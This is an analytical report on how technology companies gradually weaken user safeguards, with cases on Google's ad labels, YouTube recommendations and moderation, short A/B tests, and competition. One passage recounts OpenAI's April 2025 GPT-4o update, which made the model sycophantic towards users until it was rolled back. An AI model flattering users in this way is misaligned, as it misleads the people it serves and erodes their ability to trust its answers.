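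The convention for mixed changes may be wrong here, because a large heading that stays on screen could easily help more people than the small individual labels did. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Officially Launches Grouped Ad Label For Search Ads* (2025), the reporter suspected that the new design would lead to more clicks from confused users, at least in the short term, but had no data. A test like Yard's, with and without ads on the page, would help settle the question.

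### Whether people recognise the ads

Edelman and Gilchrist showed participants real results from working search engines, through a browser window that changed only the wording of the ad labels. Participants had to find three websites selling a particular inflatable mattress and name three treatments for leukaemia. Of the 723 people who finished, 449 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had run no searches in the window or had seen no ads.

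People who saw the label "Paid Advertisements" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". These figures are adjusted for age, education, income and other differences between the groups. Without adjustment, the average reductions in the mattress task were 20% and 8%, so the comparison with "Ads" is the less reliable of the two. The leukaemia task showed no clear effect, perhaps because people clicked so few ads in it.

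The clearer label also made people more accurate about how many ads they had clicked, which suggests it informed them and didn't just scare them off. The effect was largest among people with less education and less experience online. Edelman and Gilchrist found no detectable difference between "Sponsored links" and "Ads", so the 2010 wording change probably mattered little by itself.

The FTC commissioned its own study in 2014 and published a staff report on it in December 2017. Johnson, Jansen and colleagues (2018), who designed the study, summarise it in *Analyzing Advertising Labels*. They had 48 people use desktop and mobile pages copied from search engines and online magazines. In half of the conditions, they made the ad labels clearer by following established design guidelines. They recorded what participants did and said and where they looked. Participants could not always recognise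 ads, but they were better at it when the labels were more noticeable and better placed. Because the study spread so few people over several kinds of page, it is better evidence that clearer labels help than of how much they help.

Larger surveys confirm that many people miss ads. Lewandowski and colleagues tested a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users in December 2013. About 91% rated their own search skills as good or very good, yet only a small percentage could reliably tell ads from unpaid results. Ofcom's *Adults media use and attitudes report 2025* (2025) found that 51% of search engine users in Britain could identify sponsored links, including 59% of those over 65 and 37% of those aged 16 to 24. Growing up with search engines evidently doesn't ensure that people recognize ads. The two surveys used different methods, so comparing them can't show whether recognition has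 improved.

Sahni and Nair, in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In field experiments with restaurant ads in mobile search, they found little sign that the ads tricked people. Users tended to see an ad, consider the restaurant and later click on its unpaid listing. Sahni and Nair concluded that clear labels benefit both the platform and its users. If that also held for Google, the company would have less reason to weaken its labels. However, people choosing a restaurant may compare their options more carefully than people making a quick search.

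### What an observer could have predicted

In June 2013, the direction of change was fairly predictable. The shaded backgrounds behind Google's ads had been fading for years, ad clicks brought in money, and the FTC's guidance set no measurable minimum. An observer who expected Google to follow the FTC's new letter would have wrongly forecast stronger shading.

Between that letter and December 2026, Google made eight changes to its text ads, counting mobile and desktop launches separately. Three were clear weakenings, three were mixed, one was unclear and one was a partial strengthening. The base rate is one weakening every four and a half years if only the clear cases count, but it doubles to one every two and a quarter years if the mixed ones count too. All three clear weakenings came between 2016 and 2020, so someone who extrapolated from them in 2020 would not have expected the larger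 labels that followed.

Public tests were useful for predicting when a label would change. Observers spotted the green label in April 2016, two months before its launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Replacing Ad Label With Sponsored Label* (2022) shows the "Sponsored" label in testing in May 2022, five months before its launch. The grouped heading also appeared in tests five months early, and the yellow label took somewhat longer to reach everyone. A mobile launch was another sign, since the black label reached desktop eight months after mobile. But these lead times come only from tests that ended in a launch. Google also tested bright blue backgrounds and never adopted them as the standard.

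Reversal was unlikely and hard to predict. Of the six clear or mixed weakenings since June 2013, Google partly reversed one, within weeks of a public outcry. With so few cases, the true chance of reversal could easily be 5% or 40%. The muted response to the mobile version in 2019 would also have misled anyone predicting the reaction on desktop. The 2025 heading has lasted longer. It was still there in September 2026, when Schwartz (2026) noticed in *Google Ads Sponsored Results Label Alignment Off* that it was sometimes misaligned.

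Google is now testing a similar heading in AI Mode, its conversational search product. *Google AI Mode test groups shopping ads under one Sponsored heading* (Rijo, 2026) reported the test on October 28, 2026. Each product ad there used to carry its own "Sponsored" tag. In the test, one "Sponsored" heading covers all the paid products and an "All products" heading covers the unpaid ones. If Google adopts the design on the timescale of its earlier tests, it will launch between late December 2026 and June 2027.

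## YouTube's recommendations: from watch time to looser moderation rules

YouTube's recommendations are much harder to check than Google's ad labels, because each viewer sees different suggestions and Google keeps the ranking method private. The changes have also gone in both directions, with YouTube strengthening an important safeguard in 2019, loosening several moderation rules from 2023, and tightening some others in 2026.

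### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube designed its suggestions to attract views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. A video that promised tennis highlights but showed a fan talking in a bedroom still counted as a success each time someone clicked on it. In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour those that kept people watching, and in October it announced the same change for search. YouTube explained that year that it now aimed to increase the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on later videos. More watching would also bring video makers more revenue.

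Views fell by 20% immediately when YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time, according to the company's 2021 account, but it kept the change. The switch doesn't count as a weakening, because the measure a system is tuned for is not a safeguard, and the old measure had served viewers worse. However, watch time doesn't measure whether a viewer is learning something or being misled.

YouTube then set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. In 2012 people watched a little over 4 billion hours a month, or more than 130 million a day, so the goal meant roughly a sevenfold increase. The site was a third of the way there when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, and it reached the goal in October 2016. Paul Covington, a Google engineer who helped design the recommendation system, told a conference that the product division chose the metric and the engineers worked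 to raise it.

### What staff proposed and managers declined

Covington's remark appears in Bergen (2019), *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Daily Herald. Bergen spoke with more than 20 people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. Several said managers had rejected safety proposals for fear of reducing engagement (views, viewing time and other interactions with videos).

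Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had suggested a third category between allowed and banned. Videos that came close to breaking the rules would stay on the site, but YouTube would stop recommending them. YouTube declined, though moderators in the site's early years had already cut some videos praising anorexia from recommendations.

In February 2018, a video claiming that victims of a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were actors spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but management refused. Bergen's source did not know why, but noted that YouTube was then trying to increase viewing of news-related videos. Around the same time, an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a trial category and found that its engagement rivalled that of music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with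 the executive team did not recall seeing this experiment.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also rejected a plan that could have made things worse. In October 2017 YouTube proposed paying video makers according to how many people watched and for how long, even on videos without ads. Two people said Pichai worried in part that the plan would feed viewers more of what they already believed, while another said the payments would have become too complicated.

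A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else. She said it had spent two years working on its content problems and had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018. She also said that since 2017 it had used a "responsibility" metric that included viewer surveys, which YouTube declined to describe fully. Later that month, Fortune reported that the company had two new internal metrics, total time on site and "quality watch time".

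Surveys improve on watch time, but they still measure what viewers like. YouTube acknowledged in 2021 that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

Most of Bergen's sources were anonymous, and some had left because of the problems they described, so they may have remembered the refusals better than the reasons for them. But Zunger spoke on the record, and YouTube later adopted something very close to his proposal.

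### The 2019 limit on borderline videos

YouTube strengthened its safeguards in January 2019, when it said it would begin recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its content and would start with a very small set of videos in the United States.

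That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% average drop in watch time of borderline content between January 2019 and the four weeks from September 17 to October 14. The figure covers only US watch time that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to, so it leaves out videos reached through subscriptions, searches or links from other sites. YouTube itself decided which videos were borderline.

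Such a measure can easily shift, as it did between two versions of YouTube's announcement of its interim figure. In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time from recommendations had dropped by over 50%, while the version on Google's India blog said the number of views had dropped by over 50%. Both could be true, but they measure different things. A YouTube fact sheet says the limits applied in every market where YouTube operated by March 2021. It also set a goal of keeping views of recommended borderline content from non-subscribed channels below 0.5%.

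Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked the company's claim from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They stayed logged out so that the suggestions did not depend on anyone's viewing history. A program then estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. In a test on 340 videos, about 78% of those the program flagged were conspiratorial.

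Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the suggestions at their peak in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues considered this mostly consistent with YouTube's figures. But when they gave more weight to suggestions that appeared beside popular videos, the share rebounded after May 2019 and ended only 40% below its level at the time of YouTube's announcement. YouTube's comparison also began shortly after the peak, which may have made the fall look larger.

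The safeguard worked unevenly. Ten channels' share of the conspiratorial suggestions fell from more than 20% before April 2019 to less than 0.5% afterwards, while the share from five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues found few suggestions about the three topics YouTube had named, but many about topics it had not, such as QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in government. Someone who tested only the three named topics would have thought the safeguard worked almost perfectly.

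Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rebound: video makers had learned to get around the limits, YouTube had automated work that people used to do, or YouTube had relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Only the third would mean that YouTube had lowered its standard, and the recommendations alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Whether recommendations lead people to extreme videos

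Faddoul and colleagues carried out an algorithm audit. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains that auditors repeatedly give a system inputs and record its outputs, so that they can study it without seeing the code. Other researchers have followed real viewers, and the two methods give somewhat different results.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and Clauset (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analyzed the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The audience for far-right videos was small and did not grow, though its members watched more over time. The audience for a separate group of "anti-woke" channels grew. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little evidence that recommendations were responsible, because people's YouTube viewing matched their preferences across the rest of the web.

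Chen, Nyhan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after using a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans saw and watched on YouTube in 2020. A small group, most of whom already held strong racial or gender resentment, watched most of the extremist content. They usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, and people who did not subscribe to extremist channels rarely saw them recommended. Popular Science covered the study in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. Nyhan still saw a danger, and told The New York Times in *The YouTube Rabbit Hole Is Nuanced* that people had understated the role of social media in "demand meeting supply of extreme viewpoints".

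The results are less reassuring for simulated users. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated users to separate the system's effect from the choices of real people. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the simulated users kept watching, but a growing share came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the simulated users received at least one such recommendation.

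The studies disagree partly because simulated users show what YouTube offers to someone who keeps clicking, while browsing records show what people actually watch. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues collected their data after the 2019 changes, so their study can't show how the system behaved in 2016. Most of the data from Hosseinmardi and colleagues is older, so it is better evidence about the earlier period, but browsing records don't include the suggestions that people ignored. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023) quotes an Atlantic article whose title suggests that the world will never know the truth about those years.

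Researchers also disagree about how much a small effect matters. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites work by Ledwich and Zaitsev, who found in 2019 that the system tended to favour mainstream channels over fringe ones. Faddoul and colleagues objected that averages hide what happens to the minority who already watch conspiracy videos and are recommended more of them. I think the evidence counts against the idea that YouTube led large numbers of uninterested viewers to extremism. But the site had about two billion monthly users, so an effect on even 0.1% of them would involve about two million people.

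### Looser moderation rules since 2023

YouTube also began to loosen its rules on which videos it removes. In December 2020 it had banned false claims that widespread fraud, errors or glitches had occurred in past US presidential elections, and it took down tens of thousands of videos. It stopped removing videos for such claims on June 2, 2023. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*, YouTube argued that the ban could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence, but it gave no data. It kept its rules against misleading people about when and how to vote.

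How serious this looks depends on the starting date. YouTube clearly weakened a safeguard compared with 2021, but it only went back to where it had been in early 2020, before the ban existed.

YouTube made its next change secretly. In December 2024 it told moderators that a video in the public interest could stay up even if half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the training material. Moderators were to lean against restricting a video when its "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk", and to refer doubtful cases to their superiors instead of removing them. Videos in the public interest included discussions of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and many other topics. One video used in the training contained the false claim that Covid vaccines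 alter people's genes. YouTube had left it up as newsworthy, partly because it did not explicitly advise against vaccination.

A YouTube spokeswoman replied that the company regularly updates its guidance and also tightens rules, as it had that year for videos that direct people to gambling sites. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. The increase doesn't show whether YouTube had become more lenient, since people may also have uploaded more such videos.

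In September 2025 Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, offered to let video makers banned under Covid and election rules that no longer applied return to the platform, according to AP's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation*. The pilot programme that YouTube launched in October lets some banned people open a new channel after a year, without their old subscribers. It excludes people banned for copyright infringement, and YouTube also considers how severe or persistent the violations were. Before the programme began, YouTube promptly removed new channels started by the commentators Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes, according to Blaze Media's *YouTube offers 'second chances' to banned creators*. On a help page, YouTube calls the programme a "gradual pilot" and warns that some people who meet the initial criteria may not yet see the option to apply.

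YouTube has mostly tightened its rules in 2026, though in different areas. Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, reported that it stopped paying for some low-quality AI-generated material in July. In September YouTube said it would use automated detection to label paid promotions that video makers had not disclosed, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reported on December 6 that AI-generated music would no longer earn money either.

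By contrast, YouTube is testing a policy that gives some channels facing a ban for spam 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos. These channels can also delete everything and keep their subscribers, as Oberoi (2026) explained in October in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*.

### Political and commercial pressure

Money alone does not explain this record. YouTube has argued that borderline videos lose it revenue because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. It also reported that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If these claims are right, commercial pressure can favour a safeguard. In November 2017, during an advertiser boycott and heavy press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children, YouTube stopped running ads on thousands of channels or removed the channels.

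Politicians have also pushed YouTube toward both stricter and looser moderation. By 2019, conspiracy videos had angered lawmakers who wanted to regulate technology companies. Later, Republicans in Congress accused YouTube of censorship.

| Change | Political pressure | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: fewer borderline recommendations | Lawmakers angry about conspiracy videos | Mixed: advertisers dislike such videos, but some hold viewers' attention |
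| 2023: end of removals for false election claims | Subpoenas from a House committee four months earlier | More videos to watch and less to moderate |
| 2024: wider public-interest exception | Committee's letter two months earlier, Trump's election one month earlier | Long political podcasts stay online |
| 2025: return of some banned video makers | Committee's subpoenas, Trump's lawsuit | More channels, though without their old subscribers |

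PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe* gives the dates of the subpoenas. In its October 2024 letter, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) demanded an explanation for the removal of an interview with an FBI whistleblower. None of this proves that YouTube acted because of the pressure, and rival platforms had also been dropping their rules. In AFP's *YouTube scraps 2020 US election misinformation policy* (2023), a representative of the watchdog Media Matters said YouTube was among the last major platforms to keep such a policy.

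The company's explanation is in dispute. Alphabet's lawyers told the committee in a September 2025 letter that senior officials under President Biden had pressed it to remove content, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025). On that account, YouTube's earlier strictness was partly a response to political pressure, and loosening the rules corrected it. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, answered that none of the 20 Alphabet employees interviewed had described any coercion. He added that the rule on Covid vaccines dated from October 2020, when Trump was president, and that YouTube had agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit within days of sending the letter. Raskin has a political interest in this reading and chose the testimony he quoted, but the employees faced penalties for false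 statements, while the lawyers' letter was unsworn.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that social media platforms have commercial reasons to loosen their rules, since doing so saves moderation costs and keeps more engaging material online. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why YouTube loosened its rules on elections and Covid while tightening those on gambling links and undisclosed advertising. Political pressure explains that difference better, so I think it was probably the larger cause of the changes from 2023 to 2025. The growth of podcasts may well have made the 2024 exception more attractive.

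A forecaster who considered only revenue would have had little reason to expect those particular changes. The subpoenas were public four months before the first change, but congressional inquiries are common and many lead to nothing.

### What outsiders could and could not see

Outsiders could not see inside YouTube, so they had to rely on its published rules and the audits. The most important recent weakening was an exception that took effect in December 2024, which a newspaper revealed about six months later. The public guidelines added "public interest" content to their list of exceptions only around December 4, 2025. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) recorded the new wording at that time for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks such documents. Someone who relied only on the guidelines would have dated the change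 almost a year late.

The audits of recommendations would not have caught the exception either, since it concerned which videos stay on the site. An outsider could have noticed it by keeping a list of political videos that partly broke the rules and checking each month how many YouTube had removed. Audits also go out of date. Faddoul and colleagues would have reported a much greater improvement if they had stopped in June 2019, before most of the rebound.

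Press coverage is a poor basis for estimating a base rate here. YouTube counted more than 30 policy updates in 2018 and more than 30 changes to its handling of borderline recommendations in 2019, most of which drew little attention. A list compiled from news reports will miss many weakenings and strengthenings, and will probably overrepresent the politically controversial ones.

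## Why safeguards weaken in small steps, and what reverses them

Financial incentives alone don't explain which safeguards Facebook, Google and YouTube weakened or why they sometimes reversed those changes. Short experiments, shifting standards, weak competition and strong competition can each lead a company to weaken its safeguards, and each supports a different forecast. Several other forces discourage weakening.

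### Short tests and slow losses

Technology companies often decide whether to make a change by running an A/B test, which compares users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. Such tests usually last days or weeks. An extra ad earns money on the day it appears, but a user who trusts the product a little less because of it may take months to leave.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant earns $100 million a month and its owner makes ten changes, such as adding an ad slot or removing a warning. Each change immediately raises revenue per user by 2% and eventually drives away 3% of users, but only a tenth of those who leave do so within two weeks.

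| | One change | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user | +2% | +22% |
| Users lost during the two-week tests | 0.3% | 3% |
| Revenue the tests predict | +1.7% | +18% |
| Users lost in the long run | 3% | 26% |
| Revenue in the long run | −1.1% | −10% |

Every change passes its test. The company expects to earn $118 million a month and ends up with $90 million.

More generally, let *g* be the immediate gain in revenue per user, *l* the share of users who eventually leave, and *s* the share of those departures that happen during the test. A change passes the test if (1 + *g*)(1 − *sl*) is above 1, and it loses money in the long run if (1 + *g*)(1 − *l*) is below 1. In the example, a change loses money in the long run if it drives away more than about 2% of users, but it fails the test only if that share is almost 20% or higher.

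The tests also never compare the product with its original version. By the tenth test, the users who keep the "old" version already have the first nine changes. One remedy is a holdout group, a set of users who get none of the changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and keep a holdout group to measure the tests' cumulative effect. In the example, such a group would have revealed the 10% loss.

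The 3% figure is important, but the true loss may be much smaller for some products. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads increased their time on the platform by only 6%. If users care that little, showing more ads is profitable in the long run too, and longer tests would not discourage companies from doing it. The result may not apply to assistants, because time spent on Facebook is a poor guide to trust in medical advice.

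If short tests cause safeguards to weaken, the safeguards most at risk are those whose removal brings immediate benefits but harms that appear later. Companies that switch to longer tests would probably also reverse some of their earlier changes.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, had the same problem, except that the short-term gain was in users' approval rather than revenue. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage.

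Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were concerned about this one's changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to a few people's impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they could miss a change in personality.

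OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned volunteer trials before some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

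OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help, although satisfied users can still be misinformed, as happened at YouTube. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which published no figures from the trial. The company reversed the change quickly partly because the flattery was so obvious, so a much milder shift towards agreeing with users might have stayed in place.

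### Standards that follow practice

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers had known about problems with the seals for years and had tried several fixes. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent about ten years studying why NASA launched Challenger, called this the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a norm gradually become part of how an organisation works.

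This could happen because each NASA review compared the latest problem with what the previous review had accepted. The standard therefore moved from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986 without anyone deciding to move it that far.

In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that NASA's staff "developed a definition of the situation that allowed them to carry on" despite repeated signs of trouble. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* rejects the popular explanation that the managers were guilty of misconduct. If she is right, staff at an AI company may sincerely describe each weakening as minor, and the lack of visible harm after one change will become an argument for the next.

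Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher, modelled the pressures behind such drift. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises his model, in which an organisation must avoid going broke, overloading its workers or becoming unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the organisation towards the limit of safety. The caption to his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), says that under strong pressure behaviour will "very likely migrate" in that direction. At an AI company, the equivalent might be product managers who want fewer refusals and reviewers who have less time for each release.

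*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a simulation, but the simulation is built on Rasmussen's theory, so it shows only that the theory is coherent. The Challenger case has a different weakness as evidence, because researchers study disasters far more often than organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. Comparing AI assistants to the shuttle may also be too optimistic. A shuttle accident is impossible to miss, but bad advice given in thousands of private conversations may never come to light, so the company might not learn that it had weakened its safeguards too far.

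### When users have nowhere else to go

*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that Facebook protected privacy while it was competing for users and stopped once they had few alternatives. At first, Facebook admitted only people with a university email address. Its main rival, MySpace, was larger and open to anyone, and the press blamed that openness for crimes against children. Facebook's 2004 privacy policy promised that it would never use cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser, to collect private information. In 2007 and again in 2010, Facebook tried to break its promise not to track users, and Srinivasan credits competition with stopping it both times. It succeeded only after it had sold shares to the public and gained over a billion users, and its competitors had left the market.

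Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) disputes this history. It was written by someone who joined Facebook early and did not read its privacy statements as promises. The timing also fits Srinivasan's account poorly. In December 2009, when she considers the market competitive, Facebook overrode users' privacy settings and kept most of those changes, so competition evidently stopped some weakenings but not others.

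A federal court ruled in November 2025 that Facebook's owner, Meta, is not a monopolist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), the court found that Meta's apps had kept improving and that TikTok and YouTube limit how much Meta could profit by making its own apps worse. But the court considered only whether Meta has monopoly power now, so Srinivasan could still be right about the years when the tracking began.

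More direct evidence comes from Google, which ran an experiment of about three months in 2020 to find out what would happen if its search results got worse. On Google's own scale, quality fell about twice as much as it would if the company removed Wikipedia from its index, but revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%. In August 2024 a US federal court cited the experiment as direct evidence of monopoly power, although it relied mainly on Google's 89% share of searches and the obstacles facing new competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts the court's wider conclusion that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text ads through exclusive distribution agreements.

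The experiment probably understates what Google would lose from a real decline in quality. Three months may be too short for people to change their habits, and a permanent decline would attract press coverage that a private experiment does not. A Google witness also warned that a much larger drop in quality might lose Google disproportionately more traffic. The court was more cautious about privacy, which is closer to the safeguards this report covers. It declined to treat Google's weaker privacy protections as proof of monopoly power, because users may prefer better results.

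The same court found that Google had deliberately raised ad prices in small steps. Internal documents called a 10% increase "safe" because prices often moved that much from week to week, and Google planned to spread one large increase over 18 months. When Google studied advertisers whose prices had changed, 85% of the explanations they gave were their own decisions, competition or the season, not Google. The drift at NASA wasn't deliberate, but a company could remove warnings or loosen refusals in small steps on purpose.

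### When rivals are close

Strong competition can push standards down too. Suppose two companies each have an assistant with 50 million users, and both assistants show a warning that some people find irritating. One company drops the warning and gains 2 million users from the other, which then drops its own warning to win them back. Both companies again have 50 million users, but nobody gets the warning. Each might have preferred to keep it if the other had too.

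Companies copy features that attract users. Meta added short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to keep people from leaving for TikTok, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. The judge called the rival products "virtually—and deliberately—indistinguishable". Copying a video format does not weaken a safeguard, so this example shows only how strongly companies respond to a rival's success. Google, Bing and Yahoo all faded the backgrounds of their ads, which is a closer parallel, though all three may have responded to the same incentives without copying one another.

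Weak and strong competition can both weaken safeguards, because users leave only over things they notice and dislike. Most people notice when an assistant shows more ads, and many mind. A dominant company can add them anyway, while a company with close rivals has to be careful. Removing warnings and refusals, however, may attract users, so a company with close rivals has more reason to do it. Checks that stop an assistant from helping someone build a weapon protect strangers, and hardly any user would leave if these checks weakened. Competition therefore does little to preserve them, and the cost of running them gives a company in a close race a reason to cut back.

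A company can have a monopoly in one market while facing competition in another. A court found that Google had a monopoly in search, but Google has to compete for users of its AI assistant, Gemini. Forecasters should therefore ask, for each safeguard, who would notice if it weakened and whether those people could easily leave.

Even a company with strong rivals can show more ads if it improves something else first. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions* reports that the judge found Meta generally shows more ads only after making them better, so that it "can sell more ads without pushing users away". By the same logic, a company may be more likely to add ads to its assistant just after a popular upgrade.

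### Backlash and lawsuits

Public anger reverses a change quickly when many people notice it at once. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, Google removed most of its desktop icons within about a month, and Facebook let users switch Beacon off a month after launching it. These reversals can be incomplete. Google, for example, kept its black ad label. Public anger also doesn't reverse changes that users can't see, such as YouTube's secret exception for videos in the public interest.

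Fear of backlash may stop a company from making a change, or lead it to make the change more slowly, even if no backlash occurs. In the documents on ad prices, Google staff thought advertisers were unlikely to notice an increase on their own, but worried that "a bad press cycle could put us in jeopardy".

Lawsuits are much slower, but they can uncover hidden changes because courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. That is how the public learned about Google's search experiment. The FTC's case against Meta was especially slow, with the agency suing in 2020 over purchases Meta had made in 2012 and 2014 and losing in 2025. The court had already dismissed a claim about restrictions on app developers, because Meta had lifted them in 2018 and the law allowed injunctions only against current or imminent violations. That rule gives a company a reason to reverse a doubtful practice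 before anyone sues.

Small steps are particularly hard to challenge under antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service notes that several appeals courts have refused to find a violation by adding together acts that are each lawful. In November 2025 the Supreme Court was considering whether to take up the question.

### Cautious advertisers and restrained rivals

Advertisers do not want their brands next to disturbing material, and their 2017 boycott helped push YouTube to remove ads from thousands of channels. An assistant that earns money from ads will probably face similar pressure over conversations about suicide or violence. But advertisers benefit from personal data, so they are unlikely to defend users' privacy. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced targeted ads on Facebook with untargeted ones, clicks fell sharply.

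A rival can also make restraint a selling point, as Facebook did against MySpace and as Anthropic did in 2026 with its campaign about keeping Claude free of ads. This puts pressure on competitors and makes it embarrassing for the company that advertised its restraint to change its mind. It works best for safeguards customers can see, and if Srinivasan is right about Facebook, the restraint may last only until the company has beaten its competitors. A promise written into contracts or terms of service is better evidence that the restraint will last than an advertising slogan is.

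### Google's long-run ad experiments

Better measurement can reverse a weakening without outside pressure. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured the slow effects of ads on people who use Google's search engine. They asked whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, which they called "ads blindness", and whether good ads have the opposite effect.

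One group of users saw a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while a comparison group saw the normal ones. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during the experiment. Google had to wait months for this result, so the researchers also took a fresh sample each day of users who normally saw the standard ads and showed them the changed ads for that day only. By comparing these users with the long-exposed group, who were seeing the same changed ads, the researchers could measure the learning as it happened.

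Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the quantity of ads it showed there by about 50% over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) gives the same figure for mobile search. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures, and all the evidence comes from Google.

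Other companies have tried similar methods. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to test how members' behaviour changes over time when they see different ads.

Google's method did not protect its ad labels. The model that predicted users' reactions left out changes to the page's appearance, which the researchers found much harder to model, and Google later made its labels less distinct. The method also detects harm only if it affects later clicks, and a user who never learns that an ad misled them may keep clicking.

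Measuring long-term effects restrains a company only if weakening its safeguards turns out to hurt the business. Otherwise, the results can encourage it to go further. When Google tested higher ad prices in 2017, it found that about half of the initial revenue gain remained after advertisers had adjusted, and it kept raising prices.

### What to look for

Most of these forces operate inside companies, but outsiders can watch for signs of each.

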